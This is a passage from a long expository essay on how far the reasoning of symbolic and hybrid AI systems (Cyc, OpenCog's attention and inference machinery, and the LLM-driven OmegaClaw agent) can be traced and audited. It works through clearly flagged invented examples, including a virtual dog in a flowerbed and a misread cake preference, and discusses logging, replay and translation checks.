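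Cyc also has a general theorem prover that could in principle work with any CycL statement, but it was so slow that more than a million queries in a row timed out when they reached it. Lenat writes that his team "quietly turned the general theorem prover off" about a decade earlier, and that the only effect was to make Cyc slightly faster. An auditor therefore can't predict Cyc's answers from its statements alone, because a conclusion may follow logically from them even though no module can reach it in time.

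### The argument for trusting a trace

Lenat and Marcus argue that an AI system needs to show its reasoning if people are to rely on it for important decisions. They describe a doctor who asked ChatGPT for the source of a surprising answer. ChatGPT named a real journal and real researchers, but the article didn't exist. Cyc, by contrast, produces a complete step-by-step trace of each argument, including the origin of every fact and rule it used. Cycorp makes a similar argument to customers in *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021).

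In one of their examples, the question is whether a person watching their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc can reason that a daughter is one's child, that people love their children, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, that the accomplishments of people we love make us happy, and that we smile when we are happy. A reader who disagrees can say which of these statements is wrong.

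When arguments conflict, Cyc can show both. Suppose most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but most residents of Vitoria speak Basque, and Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Cyc builds an argument for each language and prefers the one about Vitoria because it is more specific. PLN's revision rule would combine the two into a single average, which would hide the disagreement.

Cyc can sometimes supply the kind of reason that MYCIN's tetracycline rule lacked. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, it searched for a chain of causes that could explain each of a large number of unreliable correlations between genetic mutations and diseases. For a patient with early osteoporosis, the chain might run from a mutation through a gene, a protein and a chemical reaction to the loss of bone. It might also predict slightly raised vitamin D levels, which researchers could look for in the patient's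 records. Such a trace is useful because people can test each step. But this account comes from Lenat and Marcus themselves, and they don't report how many of the chains were right.

They also call these traces arguments rather than proofs. The logic is sound, but the premises are rules of thumb. They acknowledge that longer chains are more likely to contain errors, and say that Cyc often produces arguments with a hundred steps. If each step relies on a rule that holds 99% of the time, and the exceptions are independent, all hundred steps will hold only about 37% of the time, even though a reader who checks them one by one will find each step reasonable.

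A trace may also rely on a module's results. If it records only that a module looked up Austin in a table and found that it is in the Milky Way, the reader has to trust the table. Cyc runs faster because it stores the same knowledge in several forms, but correcting the original statement works only if the software also updates the other copies.

### What outsiders found

Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, visited the Cyc team in 1994 with a list of questions and wrote a report on what he saw. Hal Finney (2001) summarized it in *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, a post to a mailing list. Cyc had about half a million rules at the time, including that bread is food, but not that bread isn't a drink, or that food and drink are normally different things. Cyc could conclude that lack of food causes hunger and that people can die of starvation, but had no connection between hunger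 and starvation. It had the relative sizes of the planets but not their actual sizes. Pratt hardly got to his questions because they were obviously too hard.

Such gaps are hard to find by reading. Someone who reads "bread is food" is likely to assume that the system also contains the obvious consequences, much as McDermott's readers supplied their own knowledge of happiness. Pratt found the gaps by asking questions. Cycorp seems to have drawn a similar lesson, because its testing didn't rely on reading alone. Jarrold's *Validation of Intelligence in Large Rule-Based Systems with Common Sense* describes a testing system for Cyc that includes regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work.

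Cyc did much better in a 1998 Pentagon test, in which each team entered 300 pages of data into its system and then had to answer complicated strategic questions. Cycorp claimed that Cyc scored higher than all the other systems combined. Finney thought this was consistent with Pratt's report, since Cyc was good at combining facts once someone had entered them. Pratt was testing whether Cyc had the facts at all. The knowledge base has grown at least fifty-fold since his visit, so his examples show little about what Cyc contains now. Finney found no sign that Cycorp had invited another outsider to repeat Pratt's test.

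Davis, who has written about common sense with Marcus, thought that nearly all of Cyc's statements were probably true because people had written them. But he suspected that different authors might use the same symbol in slightly different ways. For example, one author might write "newspapers are made of paper", thinking of printed copies, and another might write "newspapers employ journalists", thinking of companies. Both statements are true, but together they imply that something made of paper employs journalists. Every step in the trace would look correct, and Davis thought that only a very careful analysis would detect this kind of fault. This failure of grounding becomes more likely as a knowledge base grows, because it is much harder for dozens of authors to agree on what hundreds of thousands of terms mean than for a few authors to agree on a few hundred.

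Davis also reported that newcomers found Cyc hard to use and its internals even harder to inspect. The last extensive description of the system dated from 1990. The public version, OpenCyc, contained about two million facts, mostly about which categories things belong to, and a version for researchers contained five million. He wrote that AI researchers generally considered Cyc "a very elaborate failure", although its customers had kept paying for 30 years and were presumably satisfied.

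A person posting as catpolice on a discussion site around 2019 claimed to be a former Cycorp employee. They wrote that much of what Cyc produced for customers came from algorithms that staff had written by hand for each project, and that it was often hard to say "exactly where the 'AI' is happening". They also wrote that the code included different versions of entire systems, some written 20 years apart, with nothing to show which ones still worked. The same person praised some of Cyc's technical advances. Nobody has confirmed this account, but it describes a plausible way for a system with readable statements to become hard to understand, because an auditor has to follow the code as well as the statements.

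### Cyc after Lenat

After Lenat died in 2023, Stephen Wolfram published a tribute, *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World with Logic* (2023). Little independent information about Cyc has appeared since. Michael Tsai's blog post *Obituary for Cyc* (April 2025) quoted an essay by Yuxi Liu, who declared that the attempt to reach general intelligence had failed after about $200 million and 30 million statements. Liu was judging Lenat's original ambition, and a company can miss such a goal and still sell useful software.

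*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) agrees with Lenat and Marcus that language models need help with reasoning, but objects that Cyc is proprietary and complex. It suggests that Cyc may have had so little influence on AI research because it is closed. An outside auditor who can't get a copy of a CycL statement can't inspect it, however readable it may be to Cycorp's staff. OpenCog has a clear advantage here because its code is open source.

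### A readable model as a guide to unreadable ones

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has proposed using this kind of knowledge to examine advanced AI systems rather than to build them. In *A better open-source human-legible world-model*, he says these systems will probably learn an enormous unlabeled model of the world, as neural networks do now, and people will need an interface between its learned items and human concepts. He suggests funding teams to build a large, accurate and clearly labeled model to supply the human concepts, and thinks an open-source release of Cyc could be a good start. A separate tool would then try to match the labeled model's entries with the internal variables of a language model.

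Suppose part of a neural network becomes active when it processes text about Paris, Tokyo or Cairo. Each is both the capital and the largest city of its country, so a knowledge base might offer "capital city" and "largest city in its country" as possible labels. It could also provide cases that distinguish the two, such as Canberra, Australia's capital, and Sydney, its largest city. If that part's activity is high for Canberra and low for Sydney, "capital city" is the better label. A list of labels without any relations between them couldn't provide this test.

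The method can find only concepts that someone has put in the knowledge base. If the network has learned a category with no human name, the matching tool may return the nearest label, and an auditor could assume it is accurate. Byrnes expects the matches to be fuzzy, with several entries corresponding to several variables. He also says he isn't an interpretability expert and doesn't know whether the matching would work.

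Other researchers want a similar resource for different reasons. *A Community driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* argues that curated knowledge can work better than learning from data when people already know the rules, as in arithmetic. Labor is the obvious obstacle, given how much Cyc required. Lenat and Marcus suggest that language models could write first drafts in CycL for Cyc to correct.

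GPT-3's translation of a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date briefly amazed the Cyc team because it looked almost right. On closer reading, they saw that it had left out "you" and said that the date touched the blue object. A type check could catch that mistake, since dates can't touch anything, but it would not catch a translation in which the right person touched the wrong object.

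## Tracing one action through attention, goals and shared memory

MYCIN and Cyc answer questions from knowledge that stays mostly the same while they run. An OpenCog agent works in a changing world, and several processes rewrite its memory as it acts. To explain one of its actions, a person has to find out what the memory contained when the agent acted, which parts it considered and where those parts came from.

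### Two agents with short traces

*A General Intelligence Oriented Architecture for Embodied Natural Language Processing*, by Goertzel, Pennachin and colleagues, describes a virtual dog controlled by OpenCog's PetBrain program. In one example, someone mentions a tree and a ball, then tells the dog to "grab it". A standard language algorithm ranks "tree" as the most likely meaning of "it", followed by "ball". PetBrain rejects the tree because the dog can't grab one, so the dog takes the ball. If several balls fit the description, PetBrain chooses the nearest. These steps fully explain the dog's choice.

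The dog's answers to questions are easier to misread. It answers a yes-or-no question with "yes" if it finds matching atoms in its memory and "no" otherwise, so a "no" may mean only that the dog has never seen what it was asked about.

PetBrain did not yet use PLN or ECAN. *Rational OpenCog Controlled Agent* (Geisweiller and Yusuf, 2023) describes ROCCA, an agent that reasons about its plans. Geisweiller and Yusuf tested it in a simple version of Minecraft, with a locked house full of diamonds and a key somewhere nearby. ROCCA earned a reward by fetching the key, entering the house and collecting a diamond.

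ROCCA uses the action rule from CogPrime, OpenCog's design for a complete mind. Each plan is a link which states that if a certain context holds and the agent carries out a certain procedure, it will reach a goal with some probability. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) describes two uses for such links. The system can estimate how likely a known procedure is to work, or it can fill in a missing part, for example by searching for a procedure that suits the present context. ROCCA's links also include a time delay. In simplified notation, its successful plan was:

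```
outside(house) and go(key), then go(house), then go(diamond)
    → reward after 3 steps   <0.833, 0.005>
```

The two numbers are the plan's strength and confidence. The agent began with 50 steps of random exploration, storing each observation and action with its time. Software then searched these records for regularities and found, for instance, that going to the house while holding the key usually put the agent inside one step later. One PLN rule combined two more regularities: an agent outside the house who goes to the key will still be outside, and it will be holding the key. Another rule joined the short plans end to end. A reader can trace the final plan back through these rules to the timed observations.

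The regularity about entering the house has a confidence of only 0.007. That corresponds to about six observations if the constant k in the confidence formula is 800, but to less than one if k is 100, the value Geisweiller and Yusuf use in another example.

The way ROCCA chooses an action makes it still harder to trace. ROCCA combines every plan whose context currently holds, so several plans can contribute to one choice. It then uses *Thompson sampling*, which draws a random success rate for each action from the range that its truth value makes plausible and picks the action with the highest draw. This makes the agent try actions it has little evidence about.

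In Geisweiller and Yusuf's illustration, one action has a strength of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.9, and another has a strength of 0.7 but a confidence of 0.1. With k at 100, these confidences correspond to 900 observations and about 11. The second action looks better, but the agent would choose the first about a quarter of the time. Explaining why it did so on a particular occasion requires the numbers it drew.

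ROCCA earned a total reward of about 5 in the first 50 steps and, after a few hours of learning, two to four times as much in the next 50. Geisweiller and Yusuf call these results preliminary. They chose a reasoning-based system because they think it offers "maximum transparency", which is close to true in this experiment. The main exception is the decision step, which ROCCA's code repository, also called *Rational OpenCog Controlled Agent*, describes as "a hardwired module", so a person would have to read its code rather than query its atoms.

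However, ROCCA lacks the parts of CogPrime that would make its actions hard to explain. Its developers supplied actions such as `go(key)`, so MOSES did not have to evolve them. They left attention, forgetting and the recording of most internal processes for later work.

### How ECAN distributes attention

ECAN gives each atom two importance values. *Short-term importance* (STI) affects how much processing the atom gets, and *long-term importance* (LTI) affects whether it stays in the computer's fast working memory, or RAM. Ikle’, Pitt and colleagues, in *Economic Attention Networks*, treat these values as two artificial currencies. An atom earns wages when a process such as PLN finds it useful, and it pays rent:

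```
new STI = old STI − rent + wages
```

An atom's rent increases only with the logarithm of its STI, and atoms whose STI is less than a twentieth of the recent maximum are charged no rent. LTI follows similar rules.

Atoms also pass some of their importance to one another along *Hebbian links*. A Hebbian link from "ball" to "owner" stores the probability that "owner" is among the system's most important atoms when "ball" is. Total STI normally stays constant, so when one atom gains STI, others lose it.

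The atoms with the highest STI make up the *attentional focus*, which serves as the system's working memory. According to *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017), every cognitive process in the design takes STI into account when choosing atoms to work on. An atom outside the focus may have no effect on a decision even if it is true, well supported and relevant.

*Patterns of Cognition* says that calculating the best distribution of attention would be "insanely expensive", and presents spreading as an approximation that takes little computation. An atom's low STI is therefore the result of many small changes, most of which had nothing to do with the decision being traced, and doesn't mean that the system judged the atom irrelevant to that decision.

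In 2023, Goertzel and colleagues still had to move ECAN from the older OpenCog to Hyperon. Developers have since started this work in iCog Labs' *metta-attention*, a version of ECAN written in MeTTa.

### The dog in the flowerbed

Neither PetBrain nor ROCCA combined attention, evolved procedures and inference, so this example is invented. A virtual dog has the goal of pleasing its owner, who has thrown a ball across the garden. In the Atomspace, the dog's memory, running straight to the ball has an 80% chance of pleasing the owner and going around by the path has a 60% chance. The straight route crosses a flowerbed, and the Atomspace also contains a link recording that the owner is pleased only 30% of the time when the dog runs through the flowers.

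Suppose the focus has room for four atoms. "Ball", "owner" and "tree" are certain of a place, and "flowerbed" and "squirrel" compete for the fourth. To keep the arithmetic simple, every atom pays a rent of 50 and earns no wages. "Ball" passes a tenth of its STI to "flowerbed", because balls often land there, and "tree" passes a tenth of its STI to "squirrel". The dog may have looked at the tree briefly, giving "tree" an STI of 800, or slightly longer, giving it 840:

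| Atom | STI before | STI after, if "tree" starts at 800 | STI after, if "tree" starts at 840 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ball | 1,000 | 850 | 850 |
| owner | 900 | 850 | 850 |
| tree | 800 or 840 | 670 | 706 |
| flowerbed | 500 | 550 | 550 |
| squirrel | 518 | 548 | 552 |

If "tree" starts at 800, "flowerbed" gets the last place. PLN then uses the link about trampled flowers and lowers its estimate for the straight route to 30%, so the dog takes the path. If "tree" starts at 840, "squirrel" gets the last place instead. PLN never reaches the link about the flowers, so its estimate for the straight route stays at 80% and the dog runs through the flowerbed.

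When the owner asks why, an investigator can trace the action back through three processes. MOSES evolved the procedure for running straight to the ball. The procedure is short and readable, but it doesn't show why it ignores flowers. It ignores them because MOSES scored candidates by speed, on an empty lawn. PLN derived the link from the procedure to the goal, using the premises that the owner claps when the ball comes back quickly and that an owner who claps is usually pleased. The decision module compared 80% with 60% and chose the larger number.

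These records are all correct, but none mentions a tree or a squirrel. As with the link about Bob insulting his hosts, the trace leaves out something that PLN never reached. To find out why PLN missed it, the investigator needs a record of how the dog's attention moved.

OpenCog's designers want its processes to depend on one another in this way, so that when one gets stuck, another can help. For example, if PLN could not work out which route was better, MOSES might evolve a new one for PLN to evaluate. The designers call this *cognitive synergy*, and *CogPrime Overview* (Goertzel, 2012) calls it the main ingredient missing from AI so far. *Cognitive Synergy between Procedural and Declarative Learning* (Goertzel, Pitt and colleagues, 2011) presents synergy as a hypothesis about how to reach advanced AGI, and discusses it in the control of virtual agents and robots.

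Because of synergy, anyone explaining an action has to move repeatedly between the records of different processes. If MOSES evolved a procedure, for example, they also need to know which process requested it and what PLN and ECAN were doing at the time. Goertzel also argues in the same overview that intelligence depends on structures that emerge across a system's whole knowledge base. If he is right, a list of a few atoms will explain less of what an OpenCog system does as the system becomes more capable.

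Attention can also create new atoms. Ikle’ and colleagues describe a procedure called *map formation*, which adds a node for a group of atoms that tend to become important together. If "ball", "owner" and "clapping" are often in focus at once, the system may form a concept that covers all three, and PLN can then reason with it. No single observation produces that concept, so an auditor who wanted to know why it existed would need a history of importance values that might go back months.

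### What attention did in an experiment

Harrigan and colleagues' tests suggested that ECAN added little to PLN, but the test problems contained hardly any irrelevant information. The first was a tiny puzzle about smoking, friendship and cancer. PLN gave Edward a 0.62 probability of cancer, Anna 0.50, and Bob and Frank 0.45 each. Markov Logic Networks, an established alternative, gave them 0.75, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.45 respectively. The second was to sort research papers into subjects using their authors and citations, with 430,000 pieces of evidence in the full version and 1,000 in a reduced one.

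The figures for the smoking puzzle compare PLN with another method, not PLN with and without ECAN. Harrigan and colleagues predicted that attention would help more if the system also had many irrelevant facts to sort through.

In *Controlling combinatorial explosion in inference via synergy with nonlinear-dynamical attention allocation*, Goertzel, Belachew and colleagues (2016) tested this by adding random people to the smoking puzzle. Each new smoker came with five more random people. In every cycle, PLN took five inference steps, favoring atoms with high STI, and then ECAN updated the importance values. Surprising conclusions received extra STI, which spread to related atoms.

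The team averaged the results over 100 runs. As they added more random people, the number of cycles PLN needed to reach the original conclusions stayed within roughly the same range. Without ECAN, PLN failed to reach them once the noise became appreciable. It would have reached them eventually, but only after an enormous number of useless inferences.

So attention determined which conclusions the system could reach in a practical amount of time. The team had to adjust ECAN to get these results. They limited the focus to 30 atoms because it sometimes grew so large that irrelevant facts slowed the reasoning, and they rebalanced rent and wages every cycle because the system had been behaving erratically. Neither change was related to smoking or would appear in the derivation of Anna's risk, but both affected how the system arrived at it.

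The experiment used a toy problem, and the team did not test whether a small change in one atom's STI could reverse a decision. The flowerbed example shows that the rules allow this, but not how often it would happen. Attention may matter less if an agent has plenty of time to think, because "flowerbed" could enter the focus a few cycles later, before the dog starts to run.

### Conclusions that outlast their premises

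An Atomspace that never deleted anything would preserve every premise but slow the system down. The time ROCCA takes to choose an action can grow in proportion to the number of observations and plans it has stored. Geisweiller and Yusuf expect that a larger version will need a way to filter or forget them.

According to *Lifelong Forgetting* (Goertzel, 2012), when memory is full, OpenCog removes the atoms with the lowest long-term importance (LTI) from RAM. A yes-or-no setting on each atom determines whether the system saves it to disk or deletes it. Goertzel expects the system to delete most speculative concepts that prove useless and to save atoms that were once important.

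Deleting atoms with low long-term importance (LTI) can remove the reasons for a conclusion while the conclusion stays in use. Suppose the virtual dog finds that the garden path is muddy and concludes that the path is slow. Both atoms start with an LTI of 50 and lose 2 a day. The dog uses the conclusion whenever it plans a route, which adds 3 a day to that atom's LTI, but it has no further use for the observation about mud. After 20 days, the conclusion has an LTI of 70 and the observation has 10. If the system then deletes every atom below 15, it loses the observation but keeps the conclusion.

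In April the path is dry, but the dog still avoids it. Anyone who asks why will find a readable link between "path" and "slow", with strength and confidence values, but nothing about mud. They can't tell whether the dog's information is out of date or the path has a permanent fault. If the system had kept the observation of mud, a simple query would have shown that it was three months old.

ECAN provides some protection against this. In the scheme Ikle’ and colleagues describe, every atom involved in a useful inference, including the premises, receives STI and LTI. But PLN can reuse a stored conclusion without returning to the premises, so their importance will usually fall below the conclusion's.

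Saving atoms to disk is of limited help, because when an atom moves there, the atoms still in RAM keep only some of their links to it. The observation about mud could survive on disk with no link leading to it from the conclusion. Goertzel also saw that the system might lose track of what it had stored. His solution is to keep a sample of a large group of related atoms in RAM, which the system can use to find the rest. That is a sensible way to recall a topic, but the search may miss a premise that an auditor needs.

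Developers could avoid most of this by saving a copy of each atom, with its links, before the system removed it. The copies would take up disk space but wouldn't slow down the agent's reasoning, because PLN would never have to search them.

### What the log must contain

To explain the dog's run through the flowers, a log would need:

- the dog's observations, with their times, and the goals it was pursuing
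- every plan it compared, including the ones it rejected, with their truth values at that moment
- the text of the procedure, together with the data and scoring rule that MOSES used to evolve it
- the inference steps behind each link, including any premises the system has since deleted
- the importance values that determined which atoms PLN considered
- the random numbers, the settings and the version of the code

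In *OpenPsi*, Cai, Goertzel and colleagues used a model of emotion to control a virtual robot in a game, so a log for that robot would also have to include its emotional state.

ROCCA already stores its observations and chosen actions with timestamps. Geisweiller and Yusuf plan to record the spread of attention in the same form, so that the agent can learn from it to improve its own attention. An auditor could also use these records.

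Importance values would probably take up the most space in the log. A million atoms with two four-byte values each produce 8 megabytes per cycle, or almost 7 terabytes a day at ten cycles a second. Logging only a focus of 30 atoms, at 16 bytes each, would take about 415 megabytes a day. This smaller log would record that "squirrel" was in focus and "flowerbed" was not, but not that "flowerbed" had missed a place in the focus by two points.

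### Replaying the decision

Developers of an explicit system can save a copy of the Atomspace, record every later input, including the random numbers, and rerun the same software instead of logging every intermediate value. An investigator can then stop the replay just before the dog runs and examine any atom.

A replay also lets the investigator change something and see what happens. When the importance of "tree" is set to 800 instead of 840, the dog takes the path, so the extra attention to the tree made the difference. The investigator doesn't have to suspect the tree beforehand, because software could lower the importance of each atom in focus and repeat the decision. With 30 atoms, that would take 30 runs, and testing every pair would take only 435 more.

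*COGENT* (2026) includes a comparison of this kind, using a modular agent that simulates a computer user. The agent closes a window by clicking the visible close button when it has no stored instructions, but uses the keyboard when its memory contains an instruction about Alt+F4, so the choice can be traced to that memory. *COGENT* also counts actions from the inputs the agent carried out and their results, rather than from the model's own prose.

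Replay works best when it starts shortly before the action. If the investigator goes back a thousand cycles, small differences have more time to spread through the Atomspace, and any one of hundreds of unrelated changes might have kept the dog out of the flowerbed. Even an accurate list of those changes would explain very little.

Exact replay also becomes harder when processes run at the same time. If PLN and ECAN both update the Atomspace, the result may depend on which writes first. That order can change between runs, so the log must record it. ROCCA avoids the problem by alternating between acting and learning.

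A neural network is at least as easy to replay. Its weights normally stay fixed while people use it, and its calculations follow a set order. Software can record every *activation*, the number each unit produces for a given input. A network with 100 layers of 10,000 units would produce a million activations for each word it processed, or 2 megabytes at two bytes each. Given the same input and random numbers, the network will produce the same output, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. Researchers can also change one activation and run the network again, just as the investigator changed the importance of "tree".

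People can read more of a recording from OpenCog than one from a neural network. When a replay shows that the dog's choice depended on a certain atom, the investigator can see that its name is "tree" and look up the observations it came from. If the decision depended on unit 7,141 in layer 60 of a neural network, the investigator would still have to work out what that unit represented. But if the atom were a concept from map formation with an arbitrary label, the investigator would have similar work to do.

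The trace may also lead into a neural network. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* describes a design in which the Atomspace refers to patterns in neural networks for much of its sensory and motor memory. If the dog mistook a stone for a ball and fetched it, the investigator could follow the decision back to the atom "ball", but would then have to examine the network that identified the stone as a ball.

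ECAN has a similar limitation, even though its values all belong to explicit atoms. Ikle’ and colleagues say that "Economic Neural Networks" would have been a plausible name for it. The investigator can read the name "flowerbed" and its STI of 550, but in a large Atomspace that 550 might be the sum of thousands of small transfers from other atoms over many cycles. Explaining it would then be much like explaining an activation in a neural network.

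## OmegaClaw: an agent whose symbolic memory is written by a language model

A neural network might give the virtual dog one wrong atom by mistaking a stone for a ball. In OmegaClaw, an agent that Goertzel's team released as a prototype in 2026, the neural network is a large language model, and it writes the statements that the reasoning starts from. It reads the user's messages, decides what to remember, puts it into symbolic form, chooses when to reason about it and words the reply.

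The project began when Goertzel suggested rebuilding OpenClaw, an existing language-model agent, in MeTTa. Patrick Hammer, a researcher at Goertzel's company SingularityNET, wrote the first version. According to the project's code repository, ASI Alliance's *OmegaClaw Core*, the core is about 200 lines long and the agent provides "auditable proof trails for its reasoning".

Those 200 lines are a control loop that repeatedly gives the language model new messages and carries out the actions it requests. According to the developer guide *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, the agent has a working memory, a long-term memory and an Atomspace. It also has two inference engines, PLN and Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL), and the language model controls when each is used. *NAL Specification* describes NAL as the logic part of NARS.

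A programmer could read the control loop in an afternoon, but the loop leaves most decisions to a language model. Users can choose a model from several providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and it usually runs on another company's computers. The agent can also change its own memory and code. A proof trail therefore covers only part of what determines the agent's behavior.

### From a message to a reply

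Imagine that someone planning a party tells OmegaClaw, "Ana eats only vegan cakes," and later wants to know whether she will eat a bakery's walnut cake. (The conversation and its atoms are invented.)

The control loop first assembles a prompt for the language model. By default, this includes the last 30,000 characters of the agent's history and up to 50,000 characters of results from its *skills*, which are actions such as searching the web or running a command. A search of long-term memory can add up to 20 items. The model then writes the user's statement in NAL's notation:

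```
<vegan-cake --> cake-Ana-eats>.    %1.00;0.90%
```

This means that vegan cakes are cakes Ana eats. The numbers are the statement's frequency and confidence, which correspond roughly to strength and confidence in PLN. The agent finds the bakery's website and adds a second statement:

```
<walnut-cake --> vegan-cake>.      %1.00;0.90%
```

NAL combines the two:

```
<walnut-cake --> cake-Ana-eats>.   %1.00;0.81%
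```

Because both frequencies are 1, the new confidence is 0.9 × 0.9. SWI-Prolog's *Pack narsese* contains the same calculation for robins, birds and animals. The language model turns the result into a friendly reply that Ana will eat the walnut cake.

Unfortunately, Ana is allergic to walnuts. The user's statement ruled out cakes that aren't vegan, but it didn't imply that she eats every vegan cake. The language model put the arrow the wrong way round. It should have written:

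```
<cake-Ana-eats --> vegan-cake>.    %1.00;0.90%
```

With this version, NAL can still infer that Ana eats walnut cake, because walnut cake and the cakes she eats have something in common. The confidence is only 0.45, so the reversed arrow had made a weak inference look well supported.

| Step | What does it | Does the inference trail cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose which messages and memories go in the prompt | Control loop and memory search | No |
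| Translate "Ana eats only vegan cakes" | Language model | No, only the resulting statement appears |
| Find out whether the walnut cake is vegan | Language model and web search | No, unless the statement records its source |
| Choose the premises and the inference engine | Language model | No, only the premises chosen appear |
| Deduce that Ana eats walnut cake | NAL | Yes |
| Write the reply | Language model | No |

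The trail fully covers only one step, and that step contains no mistake. To find the error, a reviewer would have to compare the first premise with the user's original message. This may be possible because OmegaClaw keeps a history file, but the reviewer would need a link from the premise to the message. To investigate why the model made the error, they would also need the exact prompt, the model's output and the model version.

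Goertzel told the interviewer Liron Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, that an agent with an Atomspace naturally remembers everything it did and why. A record of its actions is very useful, but if the language model writes the reasons, they may be post-hoc explanations in Lipton's sense. The model could record that it recommended the walnut cake "because Ana likes nuts", and the atom would be readable even though nuts played no part in the deduction.

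The developers' guide suggests asking the agent which skills it has used so far. Someone can compare its answer with the program's log, which lists the skill calls as they happen. There is no equally simple log for checking its reasons.

### What the numbers and skills can hide

The confidence of 0.9 on each cake premise also seems to be a default, since nobody counted any cakes. In the *Pack narsese* example, the statements about robins and birds have no numbers attached, but the conclusion has a confidence of 0.81, so NAL must have given each premise a default confidence of 0.9. In NARS, that confidence stands for nine observations, which is a lot of evidence for a statement a user typed once.

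A language model could supply a different number, but a made-up number is no better supported than the default. An auditor who sees 0.9 can't tell whether it came from nine observations, a setting in the software or a model's guess.

TrueAGI's version of PLN for MeTTa has a query function that returns a conclusion's *evidential base* along with its truth value. In NARS, an evidential base lists the identifiers of the original statements behind a conclusion, which helps the system avoid counting evidence twice.

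But evidence can lose its identifier when OmegaClaw translates it into English and back. Suppose OmegaClaw's reply about the walnut cake goes into its history. A week later, the language model reads the history, takes "Ana will eat the walnut cake" as a fact and records it as a new statement. The old conclusion had a confidence of 0.81, but the new statement gets the default of 0.9 and its own identifier. If NAL merges the two, the confidence rises to 0.93. The guess with a confidence of 0.45 could also be recorded again this way, with a confidence of 0.9.

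Nobody has reported this happening in OmegaClaw, and its developers could prevent it by tagging every sentence that the agent generated from an atom.

Skills can also remove information before the language model sees it. In the guide's code for a web search skill, the agent gets only the first 200 characters of each result. If the bakery's page says "vegan" in its first line and "not suitable for people with nut allergies" after that cutoff, the model never sees the allergy warning. An auditor who opened the page would see it and might conclude that the agent had ignored it.

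Another skill in the guide does technical analysis of shares. For TSLA, it might return "ADX: BUY". ADX, the average directional index, measures the strength of a price trend, regardless of direction. The skill's code returns "BUY" whenever the latest value of an indicator is higher than the previous one. A share could therefore get a "BUY" signal because its downward trend had become stronger.

If OmegaClaw stored that signal as an atom, anyone could read it, but "BUY" would mean only that a number had gone up. The atom wouldn't show this, though a programmer can find it in a few lines of the skill's published code. The skill runs as a separate program on a remote service, so an auditor would also have to confirm that the service was running the published version.

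### Checking translations from text to logic

The reversed statement about Ana would pass a type check, because both sides of the arrow are categories of cake. Another possible check is to translate the logic back into English. The wrong statement would become "Ana eats vegan cakes", which is the user's message without the word "only". A careful reader would notice the omission, but someone approving a hundred translations an hour might not. A language model doing the translation might even add "only" back if it could see the conversation.

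Asking about consequences works better. If Ana eats only vegan cakes, she won't eat one made with butter. The system can infer this from the correct statement, but not from the reversed one, if it also has the fact that butter isn't vegan. A test set could contain many such questions for words like "only", "unless" and "most", with answers people worked out beforehand. Pratt found gaps in Cyc in a similar way.

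Goertzel, in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, describes another technique that would suit this problem, though he proposes it for testing mazes and robots. Researchers replace one component with a version that already has the right answer and see whether the system performs better. In the cake example, a person could enter the correct statement about Ana by hand. If OmegaClaw then stops recommending the walnut cake, the fault was in the translation; otherwise, it is in the reasoning or in the wording of the reply.

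An auditor could also have separate language models translate the same sentence, and check where the translations disagree. Agreement would be weaker evidence, as it was for MOSES programs trained on the same patients.

*Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (Leung, Shen and Ye, 2026) reports results from a system that takes translation much further. A language model converted 514 pages of a wiki about the video game Minecraft and 859 recipe files into a graph of goals and their prerequisites, such as needing an iron pickaxe before mining diamonds. The graph had 703 goals and 1,653 links. At ten seconds for each goal and link, a person could read all of it in about six and a half hours.

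A language model then used the graph to plan. Agents using the Llama 3.2-Vision model succeeded 72.3% of the time at making gold items and 66.1% of the time at making diamond items, the two hardest groups of tasks. No comparison method did better than 7.5% on gold or 11.5% on diamond with either of the two language models tested. Performance fell when the researchers deliberately added noise to the graph's construction, but the graph remained useful.

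So a machine-written symbolic memory can be compact and very helpful even if parts of it are wrong. Agents using another language model, Gemma 3, succeeded on only 31.7% of the diamond tasks, so the choice of model still mattered a great deal. The experiment measured whether agents finished tasks, so it doesn't show how many of the 1,653 links were correct.

In Minecraft, an agent also gets quick feedback on some mistakes. If it tries to mine diamonds with the wrong tool, it gets none and can look for the missing prerequisite. OmegaClaw would get no such feedback about Ana until the party.

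Leung and colleagues acknowledge that their method is circular. Language models often put steps in the wrong order, and the graph is supposed to prevent this, but a language model also writes the graph. They recommend treating the graph as a hypothesis that someone has to verify, with human experts checking it when mistakes could be serious.

Leung and colleagues consider it especially dangerous that the model may mark a prerequisite as satisfied when it isn't. Suppose a medical agent's graph correctly requires a check for drug allergies before treatment, but the model misreads a note and marks the check as done. An auditor will see a correct plan carried out in the correct order. As the researchers explain, the trace accurately records what the agent believed, but the belief was false. They suggest requiring evidence from outside the model for important steps, such as an entry in the patient's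 allergy record.

### Correct answers from wrong concepts

In the examples so far, a translation error can lead to a wrong answer that someone might notice. A system can also learn wrong concepts that still give the right answer every time during training. Emanuele Marconato and colleagues call this problem *reasoning shortcuts* and analyzed it in a 2023 paper, using tasks that included adding handwritten digits.

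Suppose a neural network labels each of two handwritten digits with a number from 0 to 9, and an explicit rule then adds the labels. The designers provide only the correct total, not the correct labels, and training adjusts the network until the totals match.

In this invented version, the training data contain only two combinations: a 1 with a 4, which make 5, and a 1 with a 6, which make 7. The network could learn to read a 1 as "3", a 4 as "2" and a 6 as "4". It would get both totals right, because 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 4 = 7. If it always gives the same label to the same digit, there are six ways to get perfect totals:

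| Label for 1 | Label for 4 | Label for 6 | Total for 1 and 4 | Total for 1 and 6 | Total for 4 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| **1** | **4** | **6** | **5** | **7** | **10** |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 2 |

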